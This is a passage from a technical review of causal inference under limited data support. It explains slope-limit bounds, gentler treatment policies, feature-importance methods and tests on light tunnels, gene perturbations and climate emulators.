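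In the trial that assigned doses between 0 and 10, another causal function could match f at every tested dose and still take any value at dose 15. But if we know that the slope of f is never steeper than K in either direction, then f can rise or fall by at most Kδ over a distance δ beyond the last tested dose. If K = 2, then f(10.5) is within 1 of f(10), and f(15) is within 10 of it.

Two functions that agree on the support and both obey the limit can differ by at most 2Kδ at distance δ, since one may rise while the other falls. Suppose all the possible interventions are confounding-removing, so a rule's excess error is the average squared gap between the rule and f, and none of them takes X further than δ from the support. Then any rule that matches f on the support and obeys the slope limit has a worst-case risk no more than

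4δ²K²

above the lowest achievable. With K = 2 and δ = 0.5, this is 4.

Some rules do better than the bound. A rule that predicts f(10) at all higher doses is never off by more than Kδ = 1 here, so its excess is at most 1. A rule that continues upwards with a slope of 2 has an excess of 4 if f actually falls with a slope of −2.

If some of the possible interventions leave the confounding in place, the bound has a second term, 4δK√Var(N), where N is everything other than X that affects Y. In model A, where N has variance 5, this term raises the bound from 4 to about 12.9.

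The guarantee requires f to be identified on the support, for example by a trial or a valid instrument. It also requires a value for K, which we cannot learn from the records for doses that nobody took. In the earlier example of a drug that becomes toxic above dose 10, the slope changes from 1 to −1. A limit of K = 1 allows both this curve and the straight line, which fit the trial equally well. At dose 20, this limit gives a range from 0 to 20, with the toxic curve at the bottom and the straight line at the top.

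### Taking the limit from the observed curve

Pfister and Bühlmann assume that f behaves no more extremely outside the support than inside it. In the simplest version, the slope of f in any direction stays between its lowest and highest values in that direction on the support. Suppose the records cover inputs from 0 to 1, f(1) = 2, and the slope over that range varies from 1 to 3. Then f(2) is at least 2 + 1 = 3 and at most 2 + 3 = 5.

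If somebody fixes the input at 2, the minimax prediction is 4, the midpoint between 3 and 5. It is off by at most 1, while any other prediction could be off by more. Pfister and Bühlmann prove that, under their assumption, the midpoint minimizes the worst-case error in general.

Their method repeats this calculation from every point in the support and keeps the highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit. In the example, the point x = 1 gives both. The limits can meet if there are records on both sides of a gap. Suppose the records also covered inputs from 2 to 3, with the same range of slopes and f(2) = 5. Then f would have to rise by 3 between 1 and 2, which is possible only if its slope is 3 all the way, so the assumption would identify f throughout the gap.

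Limiting a higher derivative instead of the slope can change the answer. The functions x² + x and 3x − x² both equal 2 at x = 1, and both have slopes from 1 to 3 between 0 and 1. If the slope stays in that range, f(2) must be between 3 and 5 for both. But their second derivatives are constant, at 2 and −2. If we assume instead that the second derivative stays in its observed range, f(2) must be exactly 6 for the first function and exactly 2 for the second, both outside the range from 3 to 5. We cannot tell from the records which derivative, if any, will stay within its observed range.

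With several inputs, the width of the range can be a better warning than the distance to the nearest record. For example, if f does not depend on one of the inputs, moving that input a long way adds no uncertainty. Pfister and Bühlmann divide the width by the standard deviation of the noise to get an extrapolation score, and advise caution when it exceeds 1. When they sorted test points by this score in simulations, the prediction error stayed low for about 75 per cent of them. When they sorted by distance instead, it stayed low for only 50 per cent, the share of points inside the support.

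Pfister and Bühlmann also tested the method on two real data sets. They used one to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from its crown area, and the other to predict the age of abalone, a shellfish, from its sex, size and weight. They split each data set into eight parts, first at random and then by crown area or shell length, and held out one part at a time. They aimed for intervals that contain 80 per cent of outcomes.

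The intervals from four standard methods, based on random forests and neural networks, contained close to 80 per cent of outcomes on the random parts, but too few on some of the parts defined by size. Pfister and Bühlmann widened the intervals using their extrapolation bounds, which removed this shortfall but made some intervals wider than necessary.

These results suggest that the assumption about slopes was reasonable for trees and abalone. But most of the parts defined by size left a gap inside the observed range rather than extending beyond its ends. The tests also concern prediction, not intervention, because nobody set a tree's crown area. Pfister and Bühlmann explain that their bounds apply to a dose-response curve only under the same causal assumptions needed for an analysis inside the support.

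### Slope limits when there is a hidden common cause

If a hidden common cause distorts the records and no instrument is available, the analyst doesn't know f even on the support. Most earlier bounds for continuous treatments in this situation assume a limit on how strongly the hidden cause can affect who gets which dose, and they apply only to doses that occur in the data. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (Zhang, 2026) uses slope limits instead, which also work outside the support.

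Let g(x, x′) be the average outcome under do(X = x) among people who actually received x′. The records reveal g only when x = x′, where it equals the conditional mean m(x). The forecast for do(X = x) is the average of g(x, x′) over the doses people received. Zhang relates the unknown values of g to the known ones with two limits:

- If we change the dose that a fixed group of people is given by one unit, their average outcome changes by at most L.
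- If we give the same dose to two groups whose own doses differ by one unit, their average outcomes differ by at most C.

L limits the effect of the treatment, and C limits the confounding. Without confounding, C would be 0. For any observed dose r, the two limits together imply that

g(x, x′) is within L|x − r| + C|x′ − r| of m(r)

In model A, m(x) = 2x. Suppose L = C = 1.5, and consider people who received a dose of 0 but would receive 3 under the policy. With r = 0, their average outcome under the policy is within 4.5 of m(0) = 0. With r = 3, it is within 4.5 of m(3) = 6, so it must lie between 1.5 and 4.5. Repeating this for people at every other dose and averaging the results gives about the same range for do(X = 3). This range contains the true average, 3, and excludes the regression's forecast of 6.

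In 2018, Kim and others proposed bounds that combine only the two reference doses used here, r = x and r = x′. Zhang shows that these bounds can be too wide, and that using every observed dose gives the narrowest range consistent with the records and the limits. The proof also assumes that the outcome has a known minimum and maximum. In the example, every reference dose between 0 and 3 has the same allowance of 4.5, so the dose with the lowest average outcome gives the tightest upper bound. In model A that dose is r = 0, but if the curve dipped in the middle, it would be a dose between 0 and 3.

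The analyst has to choose L and C, and the records can only show that a choice is too small. Moving along the observed curve changes both the dose and the group of people, so its slope cannot exceed L + C. In model A, L and C must therefore add up to at least 2. If they add up to exactly 2, the range shrinks to a single number, but that number depends on how we divide the total:

| L (effect of treatment) | C (confounding) | Forecast for do(X = 3) |
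|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |

These are the forecasts of the three observationally equivalent models described earlier: one with no confounding, model A, and one in which X has no effect.

### Ignoring directions in which the inputs never shifted

Leaving unseen directions out of a linear rule can guard against large shifts in them, as the earlier example with an unknown causal slope showed. Kostin and colleagues give a formula for the harm from using these directions. The training data identify the part of the causal coefficients that lies in seen directions, those in which the inputs shifted between environments. The analyst knows only that the rest has length at most M. For example, if the full list of coefficients has length at most 5 and the identified part has length 4, then M = √(5² − 4²) = 3.

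Under these assumptions, the worst-case risk of a linear rule is the sum of its error on unshifted data, a penalty for shifts in seen directions, and a penalty for shifts in unseen directions. The last of these is

s²(M + u)²

where s is the size of the largest unseen shift and u is the size of the rule's own weights in unseen directions. M and u add up because the true effect may be the opposite of what the rule assumes. The rule may predict that the outcome will rise by us when it actually falls by Ms.

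With M = 3 and s = 2, the penalty is 64 for a rule with u = 1 and 36 for a rule with u = 0. Using these directions can still help when shifts are small, but the benefit stays the same as s grows, while the penalty grows with s². Kostin and colleagues describe giving these directions no weight as abstaining from prediction in them.

A direction can be a combination of inputs. If past shifts always moved two inputs up or down together by the same amount, the unseen direction is for one to rise while the other falls. Abstaining in that direction means giving both inputs the same weight. For the two joined light switches, one standard fitting method also chose equal weights, for reasons unrelated to the lamp. When we abstain, equal weights protect against large shifts, but we still can't tell from them what either switch does.

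Kostin and colleagues tested their rule on measurements of gene activity in single cells. They chose 28 genes and predicted the activity of each from the three other genes most strongly correlated with it. For each target gene, the training data combined unmodified cells with cells in which researchers had knocked out one of the three predictor genes. The test data came in four mixtures, with different shares of cells that had a knockout absent from the training data. The three choices of training knockout and four test mixtures gave 12 configurations for each target gene.

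When the test data contained only the knockout used in training, anchor regression and DRIG, a related robust method, had the lowest errors. When the test data included other knockouts, both did worse than ordinary least squares. The new rule did better than all of them, and its lead grew with the share of unseen knockouts. Its error also stayed fairly stable as the test cells became less like unmodified cells, while the errors of the other robust methods rose considerably.

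The theory behind the rule assumes that each environment adds a shift to the inputs and leaves the confounding in place, so it does not cover hard interventions. A knockout may not act as an additive shift. The rule worked on the knockouts in this experiment, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will work on others.

In the earlier one-input example, where the causal slope could be anything from −3 to 3, the best rule left X out only when the shift was larger than about 1.15. Under a hard intervention do(X = t), leaving X out is best however small t is, because a fixed input carries no information about the hidden cause. If the analyst knew the slope was between 1 and 3, the best rule would be 2x. Abstaining is therefore the same as predicting the midpoint of the possible effects when their range is symmetric around zero.

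### Asking about a gentler intervention

Instead of accepting a wide range, the analyst can ask about a policy that moves less probability outside the data. *Nonparametric Causal Effects Based on Longitudinal Modified Treatment Policies* (Díaz, Williams and colleagues, 2023) begins its argument for doing so with feasibility. No realistic programme could make everybody exercise for exactly 30 minutes a day. A modified treatment policy instead applies a rule to the treatment each person would otherwise have had. It might add a fixed amount to everyone's dose, or bring people who exercise for less than 30 minutes up to 30 and leave everyone else unchanged.

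Suppose X is uniform between 0 and 1. Adding 0.2 to everyone's value moves 20 per cent of the probability above 1, outside the data, while do(X = 1.1) moves all of it there. Díaz and colleagues also describe a version of the shift that applies only where the new value is still possible for that person. Here it would add 0.2 for people at or below 0.8 and change nothing for the rest. The table shows how much uncertainty remains if f is known on the support and its slope is never steeper than 3.

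| Policy | Probability outside the data | Average distance outside the data | Uncertainty in the average outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix X at 1.1 | 100% | 0.10 | ±0.30 |
| Add 0.2 for everyone | 20% | 0.02 | ±0.06 |
| Add 0.2 only where the result is at most 1 | 0% | 0 | None |

The last policy also keeps the density ratio finite. It doubles the probability of values between 0.8 and 1 and doesn't raise it anywhere else, so an error in the fitted rule can grow by at most a factor of two.

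Some modified policies still have the problems of hard interventions. The exercise policy moves everyone below 30 minutes to exactly 30, a value that has probability zero if exercise time is continuous. For those people the policy is a hard intervention, and forecasting its effect still requires assuming continuity at 30 minutes.

For a treatment that people either get or don't, an incremental intervention changes the chance of getting it. Kennedy proposed this approach in 2019. Meixide and van der Laan (2026), in *Causal inference via implied interventions*, give the formula, in which the policy multiplies each person's odds of treatment by a number δ. A probability of treatment π becomes

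δπ / (δπ + 1 − π)

If δ = 2, a probability of 0.5 becomes 0.67 and one of 0.1 becomes 0.18, while probabilities of 0 and 1 stay the same. Estimating the policy's effect doesn't require positivity, because it never requires data on a treatment that a group cannot receive. In the earlier clinic, where doctors never gave the drug to patients over 75 with kidney disease, doubling the odds would raise the share of patients on the drug from 37.5 to 50 per cent. The patients over 75 with kidney disease would still not get it, so their unknown recovery rate on the drug would not affect the forecast.

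Trimming keeps the original treatment but restricts the population to people for whom the data have enough overlap. If we leave out patients over 75 with kidney disease, we can predict that 83.3 per cent of the remaining patients would recover if they were all given the drug. For the whole clinic, we can only predict a recovery rate between 62.5 and 87.5 per cent.

These approaches still assume that the analyst has recorded all the common causes. When there is hidden confounding but an instrument is available, Meixide and van der Laan suggest intervening on the instrument. In the earlier example with two kinds of training voucher, two causal functions fit the records. If a policy set training at two weeks for everyone, the average outcome would be 2 or 3, depending on which function is right.

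Sending everyone the large voucher would lead only half to train for two weeks, but the average outcome would be 1.25 under either function, because that is the recorded average for people who received it. Among the policies that only change who gets which voucher, this one comes closest to two weeks for everyone. Meixide and van der Laan give a general way to search for the closest identifiable policy, though the result depends on how the analyst measures closeness. They also warn that such a policy leaves the confounding in place. If motivated people gained more from each week of training, a lottery that produced the same mix of training lengths could have a different average outcome.

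### What is lost by changing the question

Koo and colleagues point out that redefining a policy so that it stays within the data changes the quantity being estimated, or "moves the goalposts". A health service about to give a drug to everyone needs to know what will happen to the patients whom trimming leaves out. Those patients may be at greatest risk, since doctors may have had a good reason for never treating them.

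The new question can also depend on which doses happen to be in the data. If f(x) = 2x in the example with uniform X, adding 0.2 to everyone's dose raises the average outcome by 0.4, but adding it only where the resulting dose is at most 1 raises the average by 0.32. In another clinic, where a few similar patients had already received higher doses, the restricted policy could apply to nearly everyone and raise the average by close to 0.4. The two clinics would report different effects for the same drug, even though their policies have the same description.

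Analysts may not need to know the effect of a hard intervention. They often compare fixed doses because this is the standard way to define an effect, even when nobody intends to give everyone the same dose. Meixide and van der Laan argue that when doctors choose treatments using unrecorded information, a policy that overrides their choices is rarely realistic. They recommend starting with the interventions whose effects the data can identify.

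The objection is therefore strongest when someone will actually fix the input. A regulator considering a pesticide ban cannot rely on the estimated effect of a 20 per cent reduction, because the response between that level and zero may be quite different. If the regulator is considering a 20 per cent reduction, that is the right policy to study, but even a modest reduction can put people in situations the data don't cover.

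### Keeping the policy and bounding what the data do not cover

In August 2026, Koo and colleagues proposed a method that bounds the average outcome under a modified treatment policy without changing the policy. The analyst first chooses a region where the data give adequate coverage. For people the policy leaves inside this region, the method estimates the average outcome in the usual way. For each person the policy moves outside, it uses the outcome at the nearest point of the region, plus or minus a slope limit L times the distance to that point.

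In the example with uniform X and f(x) = 2x, suppose the policy adds 0.2 to everyone's X and L = 3. The 80 per cent of people whose X stays within the range of the data contribute 0.96 to the average outcome. The other 20 per cent contribute 0.2 × f(1) = 0.40, plus or minus 3 × 0.02 = 0.06. The forecast is therefore between 1.30 and 1.42, and the true average is 1.40.

Combining the limits from every point in the region, as Zhang does with every observed dose, could give a narrower range. Koo and colleagues use only the nearest point because this makes confidence intervals easier to calculate. But estimation is still difficult because the nearest points all lie on the boundary of the region, which has probability zero in the records. In the example, everyone who leaves the data is compared with f(1), the response at one exact value, and estimates of such a response converge slowly.

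To solve this, they move the comparison points slightly inside the region, so that the points spread over a thin layer with positive probability. A thinner layer gives a narrower range in principle but a less stable estimate, so the final interval combines several thicknesses.

In simulations of a policy that reduced one of two correlated exposures by 30 per cent, the new 95 per cent intervals contained the true value at least 95 per cent of the time in every setting. A standard method that assumes positivity had coverage between 60 and 98 per cent, which did not steadily improve as the sample grew from 500 to 5,000. The new method's coverage was still 97 per cent when the slope limit L was set to half its correct value, but fell to 93 per cent when L was a quarter of it.

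Koo and colleagues then applied the method to pesticides and high blood pressure among 259 mothers in California's Salinas Valley. The data recorded each woman's exposure to seven classes of pesticide and whether she had high blood pressure two study visits later. They adjusted for age at delivery and education. Exposures to five of the classes were strongly correlated (0.70 to 0.88).

The analysis compared two policies, each with reductions of up to 20 per cent. One reduced all seven classes by the same proportion, which largely preserved the usual mixture. The other reduced only neonicotinoids, a class of insecticides, which produced unusual mixtures. For each of three education groups, the analysis based the region of adequate coverage on the convex hull of the recorded exposures and ages. The main analysis used L = 0.15, which allows the probability of high blood pressure to change by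 at most 15 percentage points when one exposure changes by one standard deviation.

| | Reduce all seven classes | Reduce neonicotinoids only |
|---|---|---|
| Share inside the region after a 5% reduction | At least 97% | About 75% |
| Share inside the region after a 20% reduction | At least 97% | Just over half |
| Reductions for which the standard interval excludes zero effect | Up to 11% | All |
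| Reductions for which the new interval excludes zero effect | Up to 11% | Below 5% |

For the first policy, the two methods gave almost the same intervals, because nearly everyone stayed inside the region. The estimated benefit was at most half a percentage point, and for reductions of about 12 per cent or more both intervals included zero. For the second policy, the standard method seemed to show that larger reductions were more clearly beneficial. But larger reductions also moved more women outside the data, so the apparent precision came from extrapolating the fitted model. With even a modest allowance for what might happen outside the data, the results no longer showed a benefit for reductions of 5 per cent or more.

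An earlier analysis of the same cohort by Rudolph and others changed the question instead, leaving a woman's exposure at its recorded value wherever reducing it would have required extrapolation. Its intervals also included zero, so both ways of handling the missing support led to the same conclusion about neonicotinoids here.

The study has several weaknesses. It assumes that age and education account for all the confounding. For 20 of the women, the blood pressure result came from the same visit as the exposure measurements, because later results were missing. L was based on the fitted model's slopes inside the region, which were between 0.13 and 0.15, and the data cannot show whether the response is steeper outside the region.

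The choice of region also matters a lot. Each education group had fewer than a hundred women, spread over eight dimensions, and a convex hull can contain large areas with no data. Koo and colleagues used all the records both to construct the region and to estimate the effects, but their theory requires keeping these steps separate. When they kept them separate, the intervals were 4 to 28 times as wide and therefore uninformative.

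## Evidence from fitted models and from real interventions

Fixing an input is much easier in software than in the world. To see how a fitted model uses an input, an analyst can set that input to a chosen value in every record, leave the other inputs alone and look at the predictions. However, this can create the same unfamiliar combinations of inputs as a real hard intervention.

### Partial dependence

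Let g be a fitted rule with inputs X₁ and X₂, and let xᵢ₂ be the value of X₂ in record i. The partial dependence curve for X₁ is

PD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ g(x, xᵢ₂)

which is the average prediction when X₁ equals x in every record and X₂ keeps its recorded values. Friedman introduced these curves in 2001. The formula is the adjustment formula with the fitted rule in place of the causal function. The curve therefore forecasts the average outcome under do(X₁ = x) if there is no hidden confounding, X₂ does not respond to X₁, and g matches f at all the combinations in the sum.

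Matching f there is often the hardest condition to meet. In the earlier example with two nearly equal inputs, the rules 2x₁, x₁ + x₂ and 2x₂ fit the records about equally well, but their partial dependence curves for X₁ have slopes of 2, 1 and 0. Each curve describes its own rule correctly, but only the slope of 1 matches the causal function. Even that curve gives the wrong forecast if X₁ causes X₂, because partial dependence leaves X₂ at its recorded values.

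### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a rule's error rises when an analyst shuffles one input's values among the records. Like assigning those values by lottery, shuffling keeps the input's distribution and breaks its link with the other inputs. But the recorded outcomes don't change in response, so the result measures how much the rule relies on the input, which may differ from the input's effect on the outcome. In the two-input example, shuffling X₁ raises the mean squared error by 8 for the rule 2x₁, by 2 for x₁ + x₂ and by 0 for 2x₂.

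Flexible models add another problem because they can rank correlated inputs too high. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) showed this with simulated data in which ten inputs had known linear effects. Five of the inputs had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. With 2,000 records, linear regression ranked the five about equally, but random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. When the inputs were independent, all the methods produced the right order.

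Hooker and Mentch explain this with a simpler case, in which only one of two correlated inputs affects the outcome. The records lie near the diagonal of a square, but shuffling spreads the test points over the whole square. In the empty corners, each tree in a random forest reuses an average from one end of the diagonal, so the irrelevant input seems to matter. Neural networks were instead unstable in the corners, where the predictions of a hundred networks, each trained on new data of the same kind, varied much more than near the diagonal. Larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when it was strong.

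Some of the new combinations are impossible. If a model uses both sex and pregnancy status, shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

### Methods that stay near the data

Hooker and Mentch consider several remedies. An analyst can draw replacement values from the input's distribution given the other inputs, which requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another. The analyst can instead drop or shuffle the input and refit the rule, which means training again for every input. These remedies all require fitting another model, as the full title of the journal version indicates: *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation: variable importance requires at least one more model* (Hooker, Mentch and Zhou, 2021).

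These remedies also change the measure of importance to what an input adds once the others are known. For the rule x₁ + x₂, the importance of each input falls from 2 to about 0.02 if its replacement values depend on the other input. Both inputs then look negligible, although together they account for 80 per cent of the variance of Y. Hooker and Mentch recommend removing pairs of inputs together to detect such cases.

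Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed a replacement for partial dependence called accumulated local effects, or ALE. The calculation for X₁ has four steps:

1. Divide the range of X₁ into narrow intervals.
2. For each record in an interval, move X₁ from the lower edge to the upper edge, keep the other inputs as recorded, and calculate the change in the prediction.
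3. Average these changes within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right.

A marginal plot is a simpler way to stay near the data. It averages the predictions for records with X₁ close to x, but this mixes the effect of X₁ with that of X₂, as the slopes for the two-input example show.

| Fitted rule | Partial dependence | Marginal plot | ALE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
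| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 2 | 0 |

ALE does not help us choose between these three rules. Its advantage is with flexible models, whose predictions far from the data may differ greatly from their predictions nearby. Apley simulated 200 records with two strongly correlated inputs and the outcome X₁ + X₂² plus noise, fitted a neural network, and repeated this 50 times. The networks' cross-validated R² was between 0.965 and 0.975, close to the theoretical value of 0.972 for the true function. All the ALE curves were close to the true effects, but many of the partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to be useful. ALE would have lost this advantage if the two inputs had been exactly equal, because even a tiny change in X₁ alone would have produced a combination of inputs outside the data.

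ALE can also mispredict the effect of a hard intervention when inputs interact. Suppose f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, where both inputs are standard normal with a correlation of 0.9 and X₁ does not affect X₂. Setting everyone's X₁ to x leaves the average of X₂ at 0, so the average outcome is 0 for every x. The partial dependence curve of f is flat, but the ALE curve rises by 1.8 between x = 0 and x = 2, because it adds up the effects of small changes for people who already have X₁ near each value, and their X₂ averages 0.9x. Apley regards the debate over which curve is better here as largely academic, since neither should be read without the interaction, but only the flat curve correctly forecasts the average outcome under do(X₁ = x).

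### Should explanations use combinations that never occur?

*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods based on unrestricted permutation are flawed because of extrapolation errors, and proposes three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. The argument is persuasive when the goal is to learn about the world from the model, since nothing in the training data corrects the model's predictions for combinations of inputs that never occur.

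But an auditor may want to know about the model itself. A lender's program will return an answer for any application, including combinations of income and debt that nobody has submitted. Running the program on such an application shows exactly what it would return, and an absurd answer is worth knowing about. Methods that stay near the data can miss such behaviour. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge that methods based on small local changes will show little effect if predictions change sharply at a threshold far from every record.

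Methods based on the conditional distribution can also attribute an effect to an input that the model ignores. For example, the marginal plot for X₁ has a slope of 2 even when the rule is 2x₂, which doesn't use X₁. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) notes that importance measures based on marginal and conditional distributions often give drastically different results when inputs are highly correlated, and that both have serious shortcomings.

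Avoiding unobserved combinations of inputs does not help someone who plans to create them. Evaluating the model outside the data at least shows what it predicts for those combinations, but confirming the prediction requires other evidence.

The same problem occurs inside neural networks, where researchers sometimes set an internal state by hand to see what it does. Suppose two networks each copy their two inputs into internal states h₁ and h₂. One returns 2h₁ and the other returns h₁ + h₂. If the two inputs are always equal in practice, the networks give the same output. But if a researcher sets h₁ to 3 while h₂ is 0, the first returns 6 and the second returns 3.

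Setting internal states by hand does not always expose a wrong explanation, either. Suppose a network copies x₁ into a single state h and returns h, but a researcher believes x₂ determines h. As long as x₁ = x₂, the researcher will correctly predict h, the output, and the result of setting h by hand, so only tests where the two inputs differ can reveal the mistake.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

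The earlier epidemic and eye-pressure examples belong to a larger set of experiments that D'Amour and colleagues published in 2020. In one, they trained 50 copies of an image classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. They then tested the copies on ordinary held-out photographs and on severely altered versions.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
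|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |

A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the altered ones. Thirty copies of a larger model, which had first been trained on 300 million images, reached 86.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs and showed a similar pattern.

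In another experiment, which came closer to fixing a single input, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. They then had each version compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. On the ordinary test, the versions' ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90, but the correlation between a version's gender associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

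D'Amour and colleagues attribute such disagreements to a lack of positivity, which means the random seed determines which rule a model learns. They contrast this with a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink predicted the diagnosis in the training data, so training any model for accuracy would favor using it.

Retraining a model several times can therefore reveal that the data do not determine its behaviour, but the copies can agree and still be wrong. In model A, where a hidden cause distorted the relationship, least squares would fit almost the same wrong line to every large sample.

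These accuracies can't be used to judge current models, but more recent experiments, including the engineering tests by Lawal and colleagues, have found the same weakness in validation. The climate experiments described below also tested whether new training data could fix the problem.

### A light tunnel with known causes

Altering a test image shows how a model's predictions change, but it doesn't show how a real outcome responds to an intervention. To learn that, researchers need a system where they can set one variable and measure another. They can do this in simulations such as those for NILE, but there they also choose the true function, which may happen to suit the method.

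Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024), in *The Causal Chambers*, built two computer-controlled devices for such tests, a light tunnel and a wind tunnel. The physics of both is well understood, so researchers know most of the causal relationships. In one task, Gamella and colleagues fitted linear regressions to 100 records to predict the infrared reading of a light sensor. They tested the regressions on 1,000 new records from the same conditions and on 1,000 records from each of several experiments in which the computer changed the light source, the exposure times of other sensor readings or the angle of a polarising filter.

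The regression with the most stable error used only the direct causes of the reading, which are the brightness settings of the source's red, green and blue lights. Regressions that included other sensor readings did better under the training conditions but worse when an intervention affected those readings. For example, changing the exposure time alters a sensor's visible-light reading but not the infrared reading, so a rule that predicts the infrared reading from the visible-light reading gives wrong values.

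Estimation error doesn't explain this pattern, because the rules that failed had predicted better under the training conditions. The readings were correlated because they measured the same light, and the interventions disrupted that relationship. The repair required knowing which variables were causes, but no new records. This agrees with the theory that the causal function's error stays the same under interventions on its inputs.

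A neural network in a wind-tunnel task failed for a different reason. Gamella and colleagues trained it on 4,000 air-pressure curves to infer the position of a hatch. All the curves were recorded with the same barometer settings and the same load on the exhaust fan. Changing only the barometer's oversampling rate, which affects measurement precision, made the network fail. The most likely cause is missing support, since the training data contained only one oversampling rate.

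Experiments with the devices also showed that simulations can mislead. Gamella and colleagues ran a method for discovering formulas five times on measurements of light passing through two polarising filters. The runs fitted about equally well but returned different formulas, whereas every run on simulated data from the same physical law found the correct one. Gamella and colleagues warn that methods that work on the devices may not work on larger systems, and recommend the devices as a basic check.

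### Predicting gene experiments

Biologists can change the activity of chosen genes in a cell and measure how other genes respond. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) used such experiments to test seven deep-learning models, including five foundation models that had already been trained on data from large collections of cells.

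The main test used data from experiments that increased the activity of 100 genes individually and of 124 pairs. These are soft interventions, but they raise the same question about unobserved combinations. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues trained the models on all the single-gene results and half the pairs, then tested their predictions for the other 62 pairs. They repeated this with five random splits.

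The baseline for comparison adds the two single-gene effects on a logarithmic scale. If activating gene A doubles another gene's expression and activating gene B triples it, the baseline predicts a sixfold increase when both are activated. Every deep-learning model had a substantially larger error than this baseline, which uses no data on pairs.

The combined effect of changing two genes did not always equal the sum of their separate effects. Among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues identified 5,035 such interactions, or about 4 per cent. None of the models detected them better than a rule that always predicts no change, even though a flexible model might have had an advantage here.

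Confounding is unlikely to explain the failure, because the experimenters chose which genes to activate. Missing combinations made the task harder, but the additive baseline had even less information about pairs. Much of the failure therefore seems to be estimation error. For most genes, three models made the same prediction for every experiment, and the predictions of two others varied much less than the actual results.

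A second test used genes that had not been perturbed in the training data. No deep-learning model consistently did better than a simple linear model, or than predicting the average result of the training experiments. A linear model did consistently better when it had learned about the perturbed genes from similar experiments in another type of cell. Pretraining on ordinary cell collections gave only a small benefit. The interventional data from the other cell type helped more, but only to the extent that the results carried over, so predictions were most accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both types.

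Other comparisons support the main finding. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) also found a simple baseline that outperformed leading deep-learning methods, in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*. In *Systema*, simple averages performed similarly to three established methods on ten data sets. However, the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and describes the question as unsettled.

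### Separating carbon dioxide from sea temperature

Climate emulators provide a more direct test of whether new data can repair a model. The Ai2 Climate Emulator is a neural network that imitates a physics-based climate model but runs about 100 times faster. Its inputs include sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide concentration. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failures of earlier versions to training data in which these two inputs were correlated.

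One earlier version of the emulator was trained on simulations of the climate since 1940. When Clark and colleagues fixed carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let sea temperatures follow their actual history, the emulator's global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 degrees between 1980 and 2020, much less than in the physics model. In another test, they warmed the sea by 4 degrees and left carbon dioxide at its historical levels, and the emulator predicted that the land would cool.

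A second version of the emulator was trained on climates that had already adjusted to one, two or four times the recent level of carbon dioxide. When the level suddenly quadrupled, this emulator moved almost immediately to the fully adjusted climate. The physics model changed much more slowly, because the ocean takes time to warm. Carbon dioxide does affect sea temperature here, so the high concentration eventually occurs with a warm sea, as in the training data. Until then, it occurs with a cool sea, a combination missing from that data.

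To fill these gaps, Clark and colleagues ran nine new five-year simulations with the physics model. They warmed the sea by 1 degree a year and drew a new level of carbon dioxide at random every 30 days. Across the simulations, the level could range from a quarter to sixteen times its 1997 value. They then trained new emulators with and without these simulations, using the same network design and 90 years of data in both cases.

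The emulator trained with the new simulations predicted the response to a sea 4 degrees warmer with a typical error of 0.22 degrees. It also adjusted at the right speed when carbon dioxide quadrupled. Without the new simulations, the improved design did better than the earlier versions but still responded too quickly. Forcing it to conserve energy slowed the response, though not enough. In the milder test, with carbon dioxide fixed at its 1979 level, the improved design predicted near-surface air temperature reasonably well even without the new simulations.

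The problem was that some combinations of sea temperature and carbon dioxide were missing or rare in the training data, and the new simulations supplied them. A sea 4 degrees warmer with today's carbon dioxide lies within the range they covered, so the successful forecast did not require extrapolation in these two inputs. The amount of data can't explain the difference, because both emulators were trained on the same number of years, which was fewer than the earlier versions had. Hidden confounding is also an unlikely explanation, since the emulators received both inputs that the researchers varied.

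These tests measure the emulator against the physics model, so the emulator inherits that model's errors about the real climate. It also has faults unrelated to separating the two inputs. In one of four 1,000-year runs, it abruptly changed behaviour in year 506 and warmed by 1.6 degrees in about eight years. Further tests suggested that the new training data were not the main cause.

Clark and colleagues needed only nine simulations because they had two inputs to separate and could set both. The 100 genes in the double-activation experiments form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the experimenters tested 124 of the pairs. Even a much larger set of experiments would leave most combinations untested, so forecasting their effects would still require an assumption such as additivity.
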